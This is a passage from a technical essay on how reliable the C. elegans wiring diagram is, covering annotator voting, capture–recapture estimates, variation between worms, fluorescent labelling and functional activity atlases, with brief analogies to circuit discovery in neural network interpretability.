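Such details can affect later research. Onuchin and colleagues use a network's density to calculate how many groups of neurons a method can reliably separate, and get seven for the old data and ten for the new. They give the new network's density as 11%, which matches 4,887 connections divided by the 45,451 possible pairs among 302 neurons. But the 4,887 include connections involving muscles, and a chemical connection can run in either direction between two neurons. Batta's counts, with both directions allowed, give a density of 2.8%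 for the old data and 4.6% for the new.

The 62% reflects gaps in the data as well as a second reading. Cook and colleagues extrapolated some wiring where no micrographs existed, and Varshney's diagram also had gaps. The comparison within N2U is cleaner because it involves one animal, one region and one set of images.

### Two votes out of three

To keep their results from depending on one person's habits, Witvliet and colleagues had three people independently mark the chemical synapses in each of the eight worms. They included a synapse in the final data only if at least two of the three had marked it.

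The benefit of this rule is easy to calculate if the annotators' errors are independent. Let d be the probability that one annotator marks a real synapse. All three mark it with probability d³. Exactly two mark it with probability 3d²(1 − d), since any of the three may be the one who misses it. The probability that the synapse gets at least two votes is therefore

d³ + 3d²(1 − d) = 3d² − 2d³

If each annotator finds 90% of real synapses, the rule accepts 97.2% of them (3 × 0.9² − 2 × 0.9³ = 0.972). By the same formula, if each annotator wrongly marks a synapse at 10% of the doubtful places where none exists, two or more annotators do so at only 2.8% of those places.

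With these rates, other rules give a different balance:

| A synapse counts if | Real synapses accepted | False ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A single annotator marks it | 90% | 10% |
| At least one of three marks it | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three mark it | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three mark it | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Two votes out of three is the only rule for three people that improves on a single reader in both columns.

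Voting has this advantage only when the synapse is reasonably easy to see. When d is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, so voting makes no difference. Below 0.5, voting makes detection less likely. If each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing a faint synapse, it gets at least two votes only 21.6% of the time. The rule therefore tends to remove faint synapses, including real ones, and a diagram made this way will have fewer weak connections than one from a single keen-eyed reader. This may be one reason Cook's reading of N2U contains so many connections that Witvliet's adult worms lack.

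Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose that at 5% of sites something in the image misleads all three annotators in the same way, and that at the other 95% each of them is independently wrong 10% of the time. The vote is then wrong at

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077

or about 7.7% of sites, nearly three times the 2.8% that independence would give. Voting still helps, since each annotator alone would be wrong at 14.5% of sites. But most of the remaining errors are now ones that the annotators share. Going from three people to five, with three votes needed, lowers the error rate only to about 5.8%, and no number of extra people can bring it below 5%.

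Witvliet's three annotators all used the same definition of a synapse, so if its 100-nanometre limit for receiving cells is too large, they will all tend to include the same wrong cells. Annotators also carry habits from one project to another. Witvliet and colleagues thank an S. Cook, presumably the one who led the 2019 re-annotation, for marking synapses in some of their worms.

Voting has the same limit when a researcher runs a circuit discovery method three times on the same prompts and keeps the edges that at least two runs select.

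### Synapses that both readers miss

Researchers can also use two readings to estimate how many synapses both readers missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a pond. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If nearly all of those fish are marked, the first catch must have included nearly all the fish in the pond.

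In Xu and colleagues' comparison, one annotator missed about 17 of the 119 synapses that the other marked, so both of them marked about 102. If the two were equally skilled, each would have marked about 8.5 that the other missed. For independent readers, the estimated number that both missed is

(marked only by the first × marked only by the second) / marked by both = (8.5 × 8.5) / 102 ≈ 0.7

By this estimate, about one synapse was missing from both readings, so together they were more than 99% complete. The estimate would be smaller if the 17 were split unevenly, because the product of the two numbers is largest when they are equal.

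The history of N2U is a reason to doubt such a reassuring figure. White's group had studied that worm for years, yet a later group using a different viewing method, and perhaps a different rule, added 1,109 connections. The cases are not strictly comparable, because Xu's annotators worked on another animal and already had the new software. But both annotators used that software on the same images, so their agreement cannot show what a different procedure would have found.

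The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that every synapse is equally easy to see. Suppose that the region really contained 200 synapses. Half are so clear that everyone marks them, and half are so faint that each annotator has only a 10% chance of noticing any one of them. On average, the results would be:

| | Clear synapses | Faint synapses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators mark it | 100 | 1 | 101 |
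| Only one marks it | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Neither marks it | 0 | 81 | 81 |

Together, the annotators would report 119 synapses, 15% of them with only one vote, which is almost exactly what Xu and colleagues observed. The capture–recapture estimate would be (9 × 9) / 101, or 0.8 missed synapses, but the true number is 81. The estimate fails because both annotators find the same synapses easy and the same ones hard, even though neither copied the other and they shared no bias about any particular synapse.

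The example is invented, and the real number of missed synapses may well be small. Xu's figures fit either possibility, but a third reading would help distinguish them. If each annotator had the same 92% chance of finding any synapse, as the simple calculation implies, synapses with exactly two votes should outnumber those with one vote by about 12 to 1. In the example with faint synapses, adding a third annotator would result in about 24 synapses with one vote and only three with two. A group that uses Witvliet's rule could check this by publishing the vote count for every synapse, including those the rule rejected.

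Some synapses may have almost no chance of getting a vote, for instance because the tissue preparation did not stain them or because the shared definition excludes them. Vote counts cannot reveal these synapses, however many people read the images. Finding them takes a different preparation, definition or kind of measurement, such as the antibody staining that detected missing synapses along the nerve cords.

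## Comparisons between individual worms

The 1986 reconstruction swapped the labels of PVCL and PVCR by mistake. Witvliet and colleagues later saw something similar in a larva, but the irregularity was in the worm's anatomy, not the labels. Its PVCL fibre ran around the right side of the nerve ring, as PVCR does, so the worm seemed to have two right-hand neurons and no left one. The group could still identify both cells from their cell bodies, shapes and neighbours, and attributed the unusual route to imprecise development. One of their adults had the same irregularity in another pair, RIFL and RIFR.

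Anyone who expected all worms to match might have "corrected" PVCL's route and erased a real difference. Reciprocal records should match within each worm, but a mismatch between worms does not by itself establish either an error or real variation.

### Eight genetically identical worms

Witvliet and colleagues raised their eight hermaphrodites on the same food and at the same temperature. The two oldest were young adults, about 45 hours old. The brain has about 1,300 chemical synapses at hatching and about 8,000 by that age, so the group had to separate differences due to age from differences between individuals.

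They found 3,113 connections in total and sorted them in three steps. First, they classed a connection as variable if it had no more than two synapses in two or more worms and differed between the left and right sides of the body. This rule covered 1,647 connections. Each worm had an average of 323 of these, so a typical one appeared in only one or two of the eight worms.

Next, they combined the remaining 1,466 connections into 658 left-right pairs and tested whether each pair grew stronger or weaker with age, relative to the others. They called a pair developmentally dynamic if it had a statistically significant trend and its number of synapses changed at least fivefold. They chose fivefold because the number of synapses in the brain increases by about that much as the worm grows up. They called the remaining pairs stable if they appeared in at least seven worms and variable if they appeared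 in fewer.

By these rules, about 43% of an adult's connections are stable, 14% are developmentally dynamic and 43% are variable. Stable connections contain 6.6 synapses on average and variable ones 1.4, so variable connections contain only 16% of the synapses. Two worms can therefore look much more alike when compared by synapse counts than by which neurons connect.

To check that the variation was not confined to growing animals, the group compared three adults, their own two and N2U, using White's group's annotation of N2U. About half of the connections were variable. This figure is not directly comparable with the 43%, because a connection now had to appear in all three worms to count as shared. N2U was also an older worm, and different people had annotated it from differently prepared tissue, so some of the differences may come from the annotation.

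The seven-worm rule also makes weak connections more likely to look variable. Suppose that all eight worms have a certain connection, but that it consists of one faint synapse, which annotators find half the time. On one side of the body, the probability of finding it in at least seven worms is

0.5⁸ + 8 × 0.5⁸ = 0.035

or 3.5%. If the connection instead had six such synapses, the annotators would miss all six in only one worm in 64, and the probability would be 99%. Both connections are equally constant, but the rule would nearly always class the first as variable and the second as stable. The gap between 6.6 and 1.4 synapses is therefore what we would expect if worms vary mainly in their weak connections, but also if annotators often miss weak connections that every worm has.

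### Why a size limit does not help

Ignoring weak connections removes stable connections as well as variable ones. Witvliet and colleagues found this with every limit they tried on the number of synapses in a connection, the size of the synapses and the number of cells that each synapse faces. Stable and variable connections differ in average strength, but they overlap a lot. The number of synapses in a stable connection has a standard deviation of 5.8, almost as large as its mean, so some stable connections are weak, and some variable connections are fairly strong.

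The group also gave reasons to think that the variable connections were not just annotation errors. For example, 78% of the synapses in variable connections were at release sites that also faced a partner in a stable connection, so the annotators are unlikely to have imagined those sites. But this doesn't show which of the nearby cells receive the signal, one of the main things Xu's two annotators disagreed about. A cell that lies within 100 nanometres of a real release site but receives no signal from it would produce the same pattern.

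A second argument comes from differences between kinds of neuron. If annotators made errors at a fixed rate per synapse, neurons with more synapses should have more variable connections, but Witvliet and colleagues found no such relationship. Connections from motor neurons varied least, and those from modulatory neurons, which release substances such as serotonin and dopamine, varied most. The group suggests that modulatory neurons can be less precise because their signals spread through the surrounding tissue. That is plausible, but annotators also use a different rule to find these neurons' release sites, so error rates may differ between the two kinds of neuron.

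### A core found in every sample

In *A multiscale brain map derived from whole-brain volumetric reconstructions*, Brittin, Cook and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how much of the wiring all worms share. They had only two animals, N2U and the larva JSH, so they treated the left and right sides of each worm as separate samples and counted how many of the four samples contained each connection.

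They also traced the outline of every fibre in the nerve ring to find out which neurons touch. Their main analysis of synapses included only pairs of neurons that touch in all four samples, so that a connection could not be missing merely because two fibres did not touch. They also left out a few neurons that clearly differ between the two sides or the two ages. Both choices exclude some real variation.

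Their model divides the possible connections into a core, which development aims to produce, and a variable remainder. It has three parameters:

- f is the fraction of possible connections that belong to the core.
- p, the precision, is the probability that a core connection appears in any one sample.
- s, the specificity, is the probability that a connection outside the core is absent from any one sample.

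The probability that a possible connection appears in exactly k of the four samples is then

P(k) = C(4, k) × [f × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ + (1 − f) × (1 − s)ᵏ × s⁴⁻ᵏ]

where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from four. Nobody can count the possible connections that appear in no sample, so Brittin and colleagues divided each result by 1 − P(0) before comparing it with the data.

For chemical connections, they found that p was 0.93 and 1 − s was between 0.2 and 0.3. They estimated that about 62% of the connections in any one sample belong to the core. If 1 − s is 0.28, f is about 0.33. The probability that a possible connection is in the core and appears in all four samples is 0.33 × 0.93⁴, or 0.247. The probability that it is outside the core and appears in all four is 0.67 × 0.28⁴, or 0.004. A connection found in all four samples therefore has a 98% chance of belonging to the core.

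The same calculation for the other cases, scaled to the 1,474 connections that Brittin and colleagues found, gives:

| Samples containing the connection | Chance that it is in the core | Predicted number of connections |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 451 |
| 3 | 64% | 210 |
| 2 | 5% | 309 |
| 1 | Under 1% | 504 |

The real numbers in the first two rows were 450 and 206. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has three adjustable parameters and only three of the four shares are free to vary, since they must add up to 100%. The model could fit many other sets of numbers just as well. Predicting what researchers find in other worms would be a better test.

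The table also shows the effect of merging the four samples into one diagram. Keeping every connection found in any sample would give 1,474 connections, and keeping only those found in all four would give 450. A single sample has about 890 under the model, so neither merged diagram would resemble any of the four samples.

### The referee's objection

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published, the first referee liked the idea of a core but thought that the variable part might consist of miscalled synapses. The referee pointed out that receiving cells can be hard to identify, and that Brittin's data came from Cook's re-annotation, which added many synapses, whereas Witvliet's adults had about as many synapses as the original reading. The referee did not think one could tell from the data which reconstruction was "more 'correct'".

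The referee also suspected "over enthusiastic calling" of synapses. It is easier to see whether two fibres touch than whether they form a synapse, and more of the touching pairs appeared in all four samples than in just one, whereas more synapses appeared in just one sample than in all four. Brittin and colleagues replied that they had already discarded the smallest 35% of contacts, and that this partly explained why so few contacts appeared in only one sample. That filtering weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that the synapses found only once are real.

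They then fitted the model to several other versions of the data:

| Data | Possible problem tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White's original reading | Too many synapses in the re-annotation | Similar core and variable parts for chemical synapses |
| Witvliet's two adults | Habits of one laboratory, or quirks of two worms | Similar core and variable parts |
| Connections marked in only one section removed | Smudges mistaken for synapses | Far fewer connections found in one sample; p and s changed little |
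| Receiving cells found in only one sample removed from synapses that face several cells | Bystanders counted as receivers | Similar p and s |

For White's and Witvliet's data, p was between 0.92 and 0.96 and s between 0.68 and 0.74. The fit to Witvliet's data is the most informative because its worms, images and annotation rules all differed from those of the re-annotation, whereas White's reading used the same images. The last two tests remove particular kinds of doubtful synapse, but the first would keep a false synapse that spans two sections, and the second would keep a bystander that sits in the same place in two samples.

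The re-annotation added 489 connections within the set that Brittin and colleagues analysed, about half of them marked in only one section. The additions were spread evenly among connections found in one, two, three and four samples. Random mistakes would rarely recur in all four samples, so many of the additions are probably real connections that White's group missed.

Another suggestion was to judge a synapse's reliability by its size. The authors agreed that connections spanning about five sections or more are likely to belong to the core, but said that smaller ones could be either core or variable. Only 37% of the connections found in three samples reach that size, although most of them belong to the core according to the model. Of the connections found in just one sample, 13% also reach it.

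### What the new worms confirmed

All but one of the 450 core connections, which Brittin and colleagues found in all four of their samples, also appeared in Witvliet's adults, and 389 appeared on both sides of both adults. Small size made little difference. In the reply to the referee, the authors reported that Witvliet's group had also marked 107 of 108 core connections that spanned fewer than five sections, which a size limit would have excluded.

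The variable part is harder to test, because a variable connection ought to be missing from some worms. Brittin and colleagues used their model to predict that about 330 of their 1,474 connections would be absent from two new animals. They found 374 absent, a difference they considered statistically insignificant.

However, their formula seems to give too high an expectation. With the values above, there are about 1,800 possible connections, and the formula gives the number that any four samples would miss, or roughly 1,800 − 1,474. Some of those would be missing from the first four samples as well, so they can't be among the 1,474. To count only connections that the first two worms had and the next two lacked, we need

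1,800 × 0.67 × (1 − 0.72⁴) × 0.72⁴ ≈ 240

The first two numbers give the possible connections outside the core, the bracket is the chance of finding one in the first two worms, and the last term is the chance of missing it in the next two. Core connections add almost nothing because they are rarely absent from two whole worms.

By this calculation, about 130 more connections were absent than the model predicts. Some may be the miscalled synapses the referee suspected. Others may be real but faint synapses that did not get two out of three votes from Witvliet's annotators, or may be absent because the fibres did not touch in the new worms.

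Even so, random mistakes are unlikely to account for most of the variable part. The model places about 880 of the 1,474 connections outside the core. Even if all 374 absent connections were among these, another group also found the remaining 500 or so in different worms. Random mistakes are unlikely to fall on the same pairs of cells that often, but systematic ones might, for example if a cell regularly lies close to a release site without receiving its signal.

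Brittin and colleagues conceded part of the referee's case. Their estimate of the number of variable connections fell when they used more conservative data, and they wrote that f "should not be interpreted as a precise quantitative prediction". But they maintained that variable connections still made up more than half of the total in every dataset they tried. In the next round, the referee called the evidence for a core within a looser variable circuit convincing. In the paper's supplement, Brittin and colleagues write that their results are no evidence that the variable synapses do anything.

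### Separating variation from error

A comparison of only two worms may not show why they differ. The fibres of the neuron RMF, for example, branch in the larva JSH but not in the adult N2U. White's group had noticed this difference earlier, and one of the referees took it as a sign of tracing errors. Brittin and colleagues replied that it might reflect age or individuality, and wrote in their paper that with two animals they could not rule out a reconstruction error.

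For connections in general, repeated readings offer a way to estimate how much of a difference is real. Let a be the fraction of cell pairs on which two readings of the same worm disagree, and let D be the fraction on which readings of two different worms disagree. If v is the fraction on which the worms truly differ, and the errors are independent, then

D = v(1 − a) + (1 − v)a

The first term covers true differences that the readings preserve, and the second covers false differences that they create. Solving for v gives

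v = (D − a) / (1 − 2a)

Suppose that readings of two worms disagree on 30% of pairs and that two readings of one worm disagree on 10%. The true difference between the worms is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10), or 25%. Treating the full 30% as real variation would overstate it, and forcing the two diagrams to agree would remove it entirely.

This result depends on an accurate estimate of a. If two annotators both overlook a faint synapse in one worm but see its counterpart in another, they will agree about each worm and appear to have found a real difference. If their true error rate corresponds to an a of 20% rather than 10%, v falls to about 17%. The readings should also follow the same rules. Otherwise they could differ greatly even if the animals were identical, as White's and Cook's readings of N2U do.

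Witvliet's data are well suited to this calculation because three people marked every worm. Comparing their separate readings within and between the two adults would give both a and D under one set of rules. A researcher can get the same two numbers for neural networks by running a discovery method repeatedly on one model and then on another trained from a different random start.

Comparing more worms would also help. Brittin and colleagues estimate that 20 samples from ten worms would be enough to identify all the core contacts between fibres, and the same reasoning should work for synapses. With the values used above, a core connection would appear in about 19 of 20 samples on average and a variable one in about six, so few connections would be hard to classify as core or variable. However, a mistake that annotators make in nearly every worm would still be counted as a core connection.

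The estimate also assumes that the two sides of a worm are as independent as two worms. Brittin and colleagues found that the larva's left side matched the adult's left side no better than the adult's right side. That rules out a consistent difference between left and right, but the two sides of one animal still share the same age, history and preparation. The 20 sides of ten worms may therefore provide less information than 20 separate samples.

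### A newer comparison across ages

Identifying contacts between fibres requires less judgement than identifying synapses. In *Exploring neurodevelopment via spatiotemporal collation of anatomical networks with NeuroSC*, Koonce, Emerson and colleagues compared these contacts in seven published image datasets, from newly hatched larvae to adults. Because laboratories had prepared the images differently, the group chose a separate distance limit for each dataset to decide which fibres were neighbours. They then grouped neurons with similar sets of neighbours.

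The same four main layers appeared at every age, although some neurons moved between groups. The layer with most of the neurons for quick, reflexive head movements changed least, while the two layers with most of the neurons involved in learned behaviour changed most. This suggests that variation is uneven across the brain, and that a mismatch is more likely to be real in some regions than in others.

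The exact boundaries of the layers are less certain. Brittin and colleagues used a different method and found five groups, which broke up when the researchers analysed contacts that did not appear in all four of their samples. Koonce and colleagues suggest that some neurons changed groups as the worms developed. But the existing images they reused showed only one worm at most ages, so a neuron that seems to move as the animal grows may have been in a different place in that individual.

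## Checks of the wiring diagram against other measurements

Every comparison so far relies on people reading electron micrographs. Other methods have different weaknesses, so they can reveal mistakes that every annotator makes. Fluorescent labels and antibodies show synapses under a light microscope, and recordings of neural activity show whether a signal from one neuron reaches another.

### Labelling a synapse in a living worm

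Biologists can mark the synapses between two chosen neurons with a technique called GRASP, which uses a green fluorescent protein split into two pieces that don't glow alone. Researchers alter the worm's genes so that each neuron makes a different piece, anchored to the outside of the cell. The pieces join and glow where the two cells meet. To mark only the synapses, at least one of the anchors must be a protein that gathers there. If both anchors are proteins found all over the membrane, the whole contact glows.

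*Understanding Synaptogenesis and Functional Connectome in C. elegans by Imaging Technology* describes cases where GRASP agreed with micrographs. For example, labels on the neuron AIY and a neighbouring glial (non-neuronal) cell glowed only in a restricted area, consistent with the 1986 reconstruction. GRASP also reproduced the known connections of HSN, a neuron that controls egg-laying, and showed how they change in mutants that lack a protein HSN needs to find its partners.

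This agreement is good evidence because a smudge on a micrograph doesn't affect whether the GRASP protein glows. But GRASP may share one weakness with micrographs. If only the sending neuron's piece of the protein is tied to synapses, a neuron close to the release site might glow even if it isn't a synaptic partner.

The main advantage of labelling synapses in living worms is sample size. *Toolkits for detailed and high-throughput interrogation of synapses in C. elegans* notes that electron microscopy is so laborious that biologists still know little about how connections vary between worms. If 60% of worms have a certain connection, two reconstructed worms will both have it 36% of the time and both lack it 16% of the time, so they reveal little about how common it is. Labelling it in 50 living worms would usually give an estimate within about 14 percentage points of the truth. But researchers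 have to choose the pair of neurons in advance, and labels are hard to score where synapses are crowded, as in the nerve ring.

One correction that Cook and colleagues made to the 1986 diagram followed evidence from fluorescence. The sublateral cords are thin bundles of fibres that run along the body. White's group had no data for them in front of or behind the nerve ring, so it reported no junctions between the cords' motor neurons and the body muscles. Immunofluorescence, which uses glowing antibodies that stick to a chosen protein, revealed synapses there, and sampling several animals confirmed them. Cook and colleagues also reclassified SIA and SIB, whose fibres run in these cords, as motor neurons. But they did not reconstruct the cords, so the evidence that these synapses exist is much stronger than the evidence for their number or exact partners.

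### The antibody estimate

Varshney and colleagues also used antibodies to estimate that about 5% of chemical synapses were missing from the wiring diagram. The gaps are along the sublateral cords, parts of the lateral cords and the middle of the dorsal cord.

If the 5% applies to the 6,393 synapses between neurons, the full number would be about 6,730 (6,393 / 0.95), with about 340 missing. If it also covers the 1,410 junctions with muscles, about 410 would be missing. Capture–recapture could not have produced the 5% estimate, because annotators cannot find synapses in slices that were not photographed.

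The estimate covers gaps in the micrographs, so it provides little information about faint synapses that annotators overlooked in well-photographed regions. It does not conflict with the 62% more connections between neurons in Cook's diagram, partly for this reason and partly because the 62% refers to connections rather than synapses.

### Stimulating one neuron and recording the others

Labels show where a synapse is, but not whether a signal crosses it. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons contain a protein that light can activate, an indicator that brightens when calcium rises in an active neuron, and coloured proteins that help identify each cell.

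The group held each worm still, aimed a pulse of light lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at one neuron, and recorded the other neurons in the head. They stimulated a new neuron every 30 seconds, in mostly random order, for up to 40 minutes. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately. They measured each of these pairs between 1 and 59 times.

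A pair counted as functionally connected if the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed, and about 5% of those should be false positives. A separate test identified pairs that reliably showed no response. Many pairs passed neither test, so a pair without a functional connection in the atlas may have inconclusive data.

A functional connection can also be indirect. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, stimulating A may activate C even though A and C share no synapse. The shortest route through the wiring diagram between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

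Some responses matched the wiring well. Stimulating AVER activated AVAR, as expected from the many synapses between AVE and AVA. Directly connected neurons were also more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart. Yet a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

To take indirect routes into account, Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the wiring diagram. They set the strength of each connection from anatomical data and used gene expression to estimate whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger measured ones. Over all pairs, however, the agreement was poor, with an R² below zero:

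R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average response)

A perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing the average response for every pair gives 0. A negative value means the predictions were worse than that guess, which is possible here because the group fitted a line that had to pass through zero.

They then used a computer to optimize the strength and sign of every connection, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor, so they looked for signals that travel outside the wiring.

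### Signals outside synapses

Neurons can release neuropeptides and other substances that drift through the tissue to cells the neurons do not touch. They release many of these substances from dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein involved in this release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring diagram.

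The neuron RID is the clearest example. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it produced strong responses in URX, ADL and AWB. The shortest routes to the cells tested are two or three steps long and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four wiring diagrams. In the mutants, the responses were weak or absent. All three kinds of neuron have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, so neuropeptides diffusing from RID explain the responses much better than missed synapses do.

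Across the atlas, 53 pairs, about 4% of the functional connections, were connected in normal worms but reliably unresponsive in the mutants. The true share is probably higher, because a pair that communicates by both routes would still respond in the mutants. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of neuropeptide signalling, based on gene expression, anatomy and tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors. The mapped connections are dense, but a neuron with the right receptor will not necessarily receive enough neuropeptide to respond.

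The atlas also has errors and gaps. The engineered worms crawled at about 0.02 mm per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their nervous systems may not work normally. Inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active. A connection that works only when a worm is hungry or moving might not appear.

One check suggests that the atlas nevertheless captures something general. When Randi and colleagues recorded spontaneous activity in worms without the light-activated protein, the atlas predicted which neurons were active together better than synapse counts or the simulation did.

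### Later attempts to explain the gap

*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2025) compares the overall organization of the two networks. Only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, are highly connected hubs in both. Groups of closely wired neurons mostly don't match the groups in the signalling network. The pharynx is the exception, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025).

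Another study from the same laboratory was more favourable to the wiring diagram. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024) describes a model in which signals travel only along known connections, with strengths learned from recordings of stimulated worms. The researchers trained it on part of the atlas data and tested it on the rest. It captured responses even between neurons with no direct synapse. The Transmitter reports that the model performed poorly when the researchers scrambled the wiring or removed the restriction to known connections. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

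Scrambling the wiring still lets the model adjust many connection strengths but puts the connections in the wrong places, so the model's poor performance with scrambled wiring shows that the real positions contain information about activity. This result also suggests that the 2023 simulation failed partly because of how it turned synapses into predicted responses.

But this supports the diagram as a whole more than any single connection. If the diagram lacks a connection from A to B, the model may learn a strong route through C instead and still predict B's response. Hannes Bülow, one of Cook's co-authors, told The Transmitter that people can't tell where the causality in the model comes from. He suggested testing the model on sensory pathways that biologists understand fairly well.

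### Editing the diagram to fit the activity

In *Symmetries and synchronization from whole-neural activity in C. elegans connectome*, Avila, Augusto and colleagues (2024) used recordings of neural activity to change the wiring diagram. They studied 21 motor neurons for crawling backward and the three pairs of interneurons that command them, AVA, AVD and AVE. They recorded eight immobilized worms for ten minutes each, then grouped motor neurons whose activity closely matched.

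The method relies on a result from graph theory. Suppose the neurons are divided into groups, and every neuron in a group receives the same number of connections from each group in the network. If the neurons and connections also behave alike, the neurons in each group can stay synchronized because they receive the same signals. This grouping is called a balanced colouring, with one colour for each group.

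Varshney's diagram does not have this property for the groups that Avila and colleagues observed, so they wrote a program to find the fewest edits that would produce it. For every existing connection, the program decides whether to remove it, and for every absent one, whether to add it. It minimizes

cost = α × (connections removed) + β × (connections added)

while keeping the colouring balanced. The weights α and β set the relative cost of the two kinds of edit.

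Suppose three motor neurons are active together and AVE connects to two of them. The program can add the third connection or remove the other two. If α and β are equal, it adds the third, matching the majority of the group. If the group had only two neurons and AVE connected to one, adding and removing a connection would carry the same penalty, and the activity would give no reason to prefer either.

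Avila and colleagues chose a solution with seven groups of motor neurons and edits equal to 21.88% of the connections, below the 25% that they took as a typical difference between worms. They had first merged the left and right members of each interneuron pair. For one division into three groups, merging reduced the edits from 38.54% to 26.04%.

To test the result, they shuffled the neurons' names about 1,000 times while keeping the group sizes the same. Only 3.3% of the shuffled groupings needed as few edits as the real one. However, they chose this grouping because it had the lowest such percentage, and they list eight from the same analysis. In eight independent tests of random groupings, the chance of at least one result this low would be

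1 − 0.967⁸ ≈ 0.24

or 24%. The groupings overlap, so the real chance is probably lower than that, but it is higher than 3.3%. Some simpler groupings had results as low as 0.3%, which makes a link between wiring and synchrony more plausible, although these were also the best of many.

Even a real link would not show that the edits are correct, because neurons can synchronize without having the same inputs. All the motor neurons followed the activity of AVA, so one strong shared command might be enough to synchronize them. Gap junctions, which the analysis left out, could also synchronize neurons. The program required every neuron in a group to receive the same number of connections from AVD, but AVD was inactive in the recordings, so they provide no direct evidence about those connections.

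The program forced the edited graph to fit the observed groups, so the fit cannot confirm the edits. Avila and colleagues present the graph as an idealized version and do not expect any worm to match it exactly. They propose testing it by interfering with AVA, AVD and AVE separately. Labelling an added connection with GRASP would test that edit more directly. The same circularity would arise if a researcher added edges to a neural network circuit until it reproduced the model's output, then cited its faithfulness on the same prompts as confirmation.

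### What a mismatch means

A mismatch between wiring and activity can come from an error in either source, but it can also occur when both are right:

| Mismatch | Possible errors | Explanations if both are right | Useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse but no response | An annotator counted a bystander; the recording missed a weak response | The connection is inactive in that state; two routes cancel out | Label the pair; stimulate it in other conditions |
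| Response but no synapse | An annotator missed a synapse; the researchers misidentified a neuron | The signal took an indirect route or travelled outside synapses | Remove neurons along the route; test *unc-31* mutants |

A missing response is usually weak evidence against a synapse. Suppose that 20% of directly connected pairs respond clearly, compared with 5% of other pairs. If the odds of a synapse are 9 to 1 based on the micrographs, a missing response lowers them only to about 7.6 to 1 (9 × 0.80 / 0.95), while a clear response raises them to 36 to 1 (9 × 0.20 / 0.05). Deleting every synapse without a measured response would therefore remove many real ones.

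Keeping the measurements separate is safer. Simeon, Astrom and colleagues (2024), in *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data*, give each pair of neurons separate values for chemical synapses, gap junctions and, optionally, functional strength. They warn that including every functional value, however weak, could connect nearly every neuron to every other.

Neural network researchers need the same distinction. If attribution patching and activation patching disagree about the same edge under the same conditions, the attribution estimate is wrong. But a connection can have a large weight and still have no effect when patched, because weight and patching effect are different measurements.

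## Matching the parts of a circuit across methods and models

Every comparison of worm records so far has depended on each neuron having the same name in every record. The parts of a neural network do not always have shared names, so a researcher may have to work out which parts of two circuits correspond before checking whether the circuits share an edge.

### How a worm neuron gets its name

Witvliet and colleagues identified each neuron by the position of its cell body, the route of its fibre and other details of its shape. No single feature was completely reliable. Fibres such as PVCL's sometimes took an unusual route, and in one larva CEPDL's cell body was in a different cluster than usual. But each cell's combination of features and physical neighbours was unique, so the group could name every neuron in all eight worms.

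None of these features is a synapse. If biologists named neurons by their synaptic partners, the wiring of two worms would appear to match partly because of the naming. Suppose that, with neurons named by anatomy, one worm has the connections A to B and B to C, while another has A to C and C to B. The worms share no connections. Someone who ignored the anatomy and chose the names that gave the best match would swap B and C in the second worm and report perfect agreement.

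In practice the separation was not quite complete, because White's group rechecked a fibre's label when its synapses changed suddenly.

### Naming neurons from their connections alone

*Seeded Graph Matching Via Joint Optimization of Fidelity and Commensurability* (Lyzinski, Adali and colleagues, 2014) tested how well connections alone can identify a neuron. It treated the worm's chemical synapses and gap junctions as two separate graphs of the same cells, and used an algorithm to try to pair each neuron in one graph with itself in the other. Of the 279 neurons in the diagram, 26 have no gap junctions, which left 253 to match (Chen, Vogelstein and colleagues, 2018, *A Joint Graph Inference Case Study*).

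In graph matching, the aim is to find the pairing with the fewest disagreements, meaning pairs of neurons that connect in one graph but not in the other. If A and B are the two adjacency matrices, the task is to find the reordering P that minimizes

‖A − PBPᵀ‖

where PBPᵀ is B with its rows and columns reordered, and the bars measure the total size of the differences. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best answer for large graphs, so researchers use approximations. They can also give the algorithm some correct pairs, called seeds. Lyzinski's algorithm placed all the neurons in one space, with similarly connected neurons close together and the two copies of each seed in nearly the same place. It then paired the remaining neurons by distance.

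With 50 seeds, the method correctly paired about 5% of the other 203 neurons, or roughly ten. Random pairing would get one right on average. With 100 seeds, the method paired about 10% of the other 153 correctly. Matching either graph to itself with 100 seeds had a success rate of over 97%.

The algorithm therefore works well on identical graphs, and the low score comes mostly from differences between chemical and electrical wiring. Matching one worm's chemical diagram to its electrical diagram is a hard test, since two worms' chemical diagrams would resemble each other more. Still, the result shows that a partial similarity can be far above chance and yet nearly useless for naming individual cells.

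### One trained model

This problem does not arise within one trained model. Every attention head and neuron is identified by its layer and its number within that layer. Two researchers with the same model file mean the same component by "layer 9, head 6", so they can compare their edge lists directly. If two discovery methods produce circuits with little overlap, mismatched names are not the reason.

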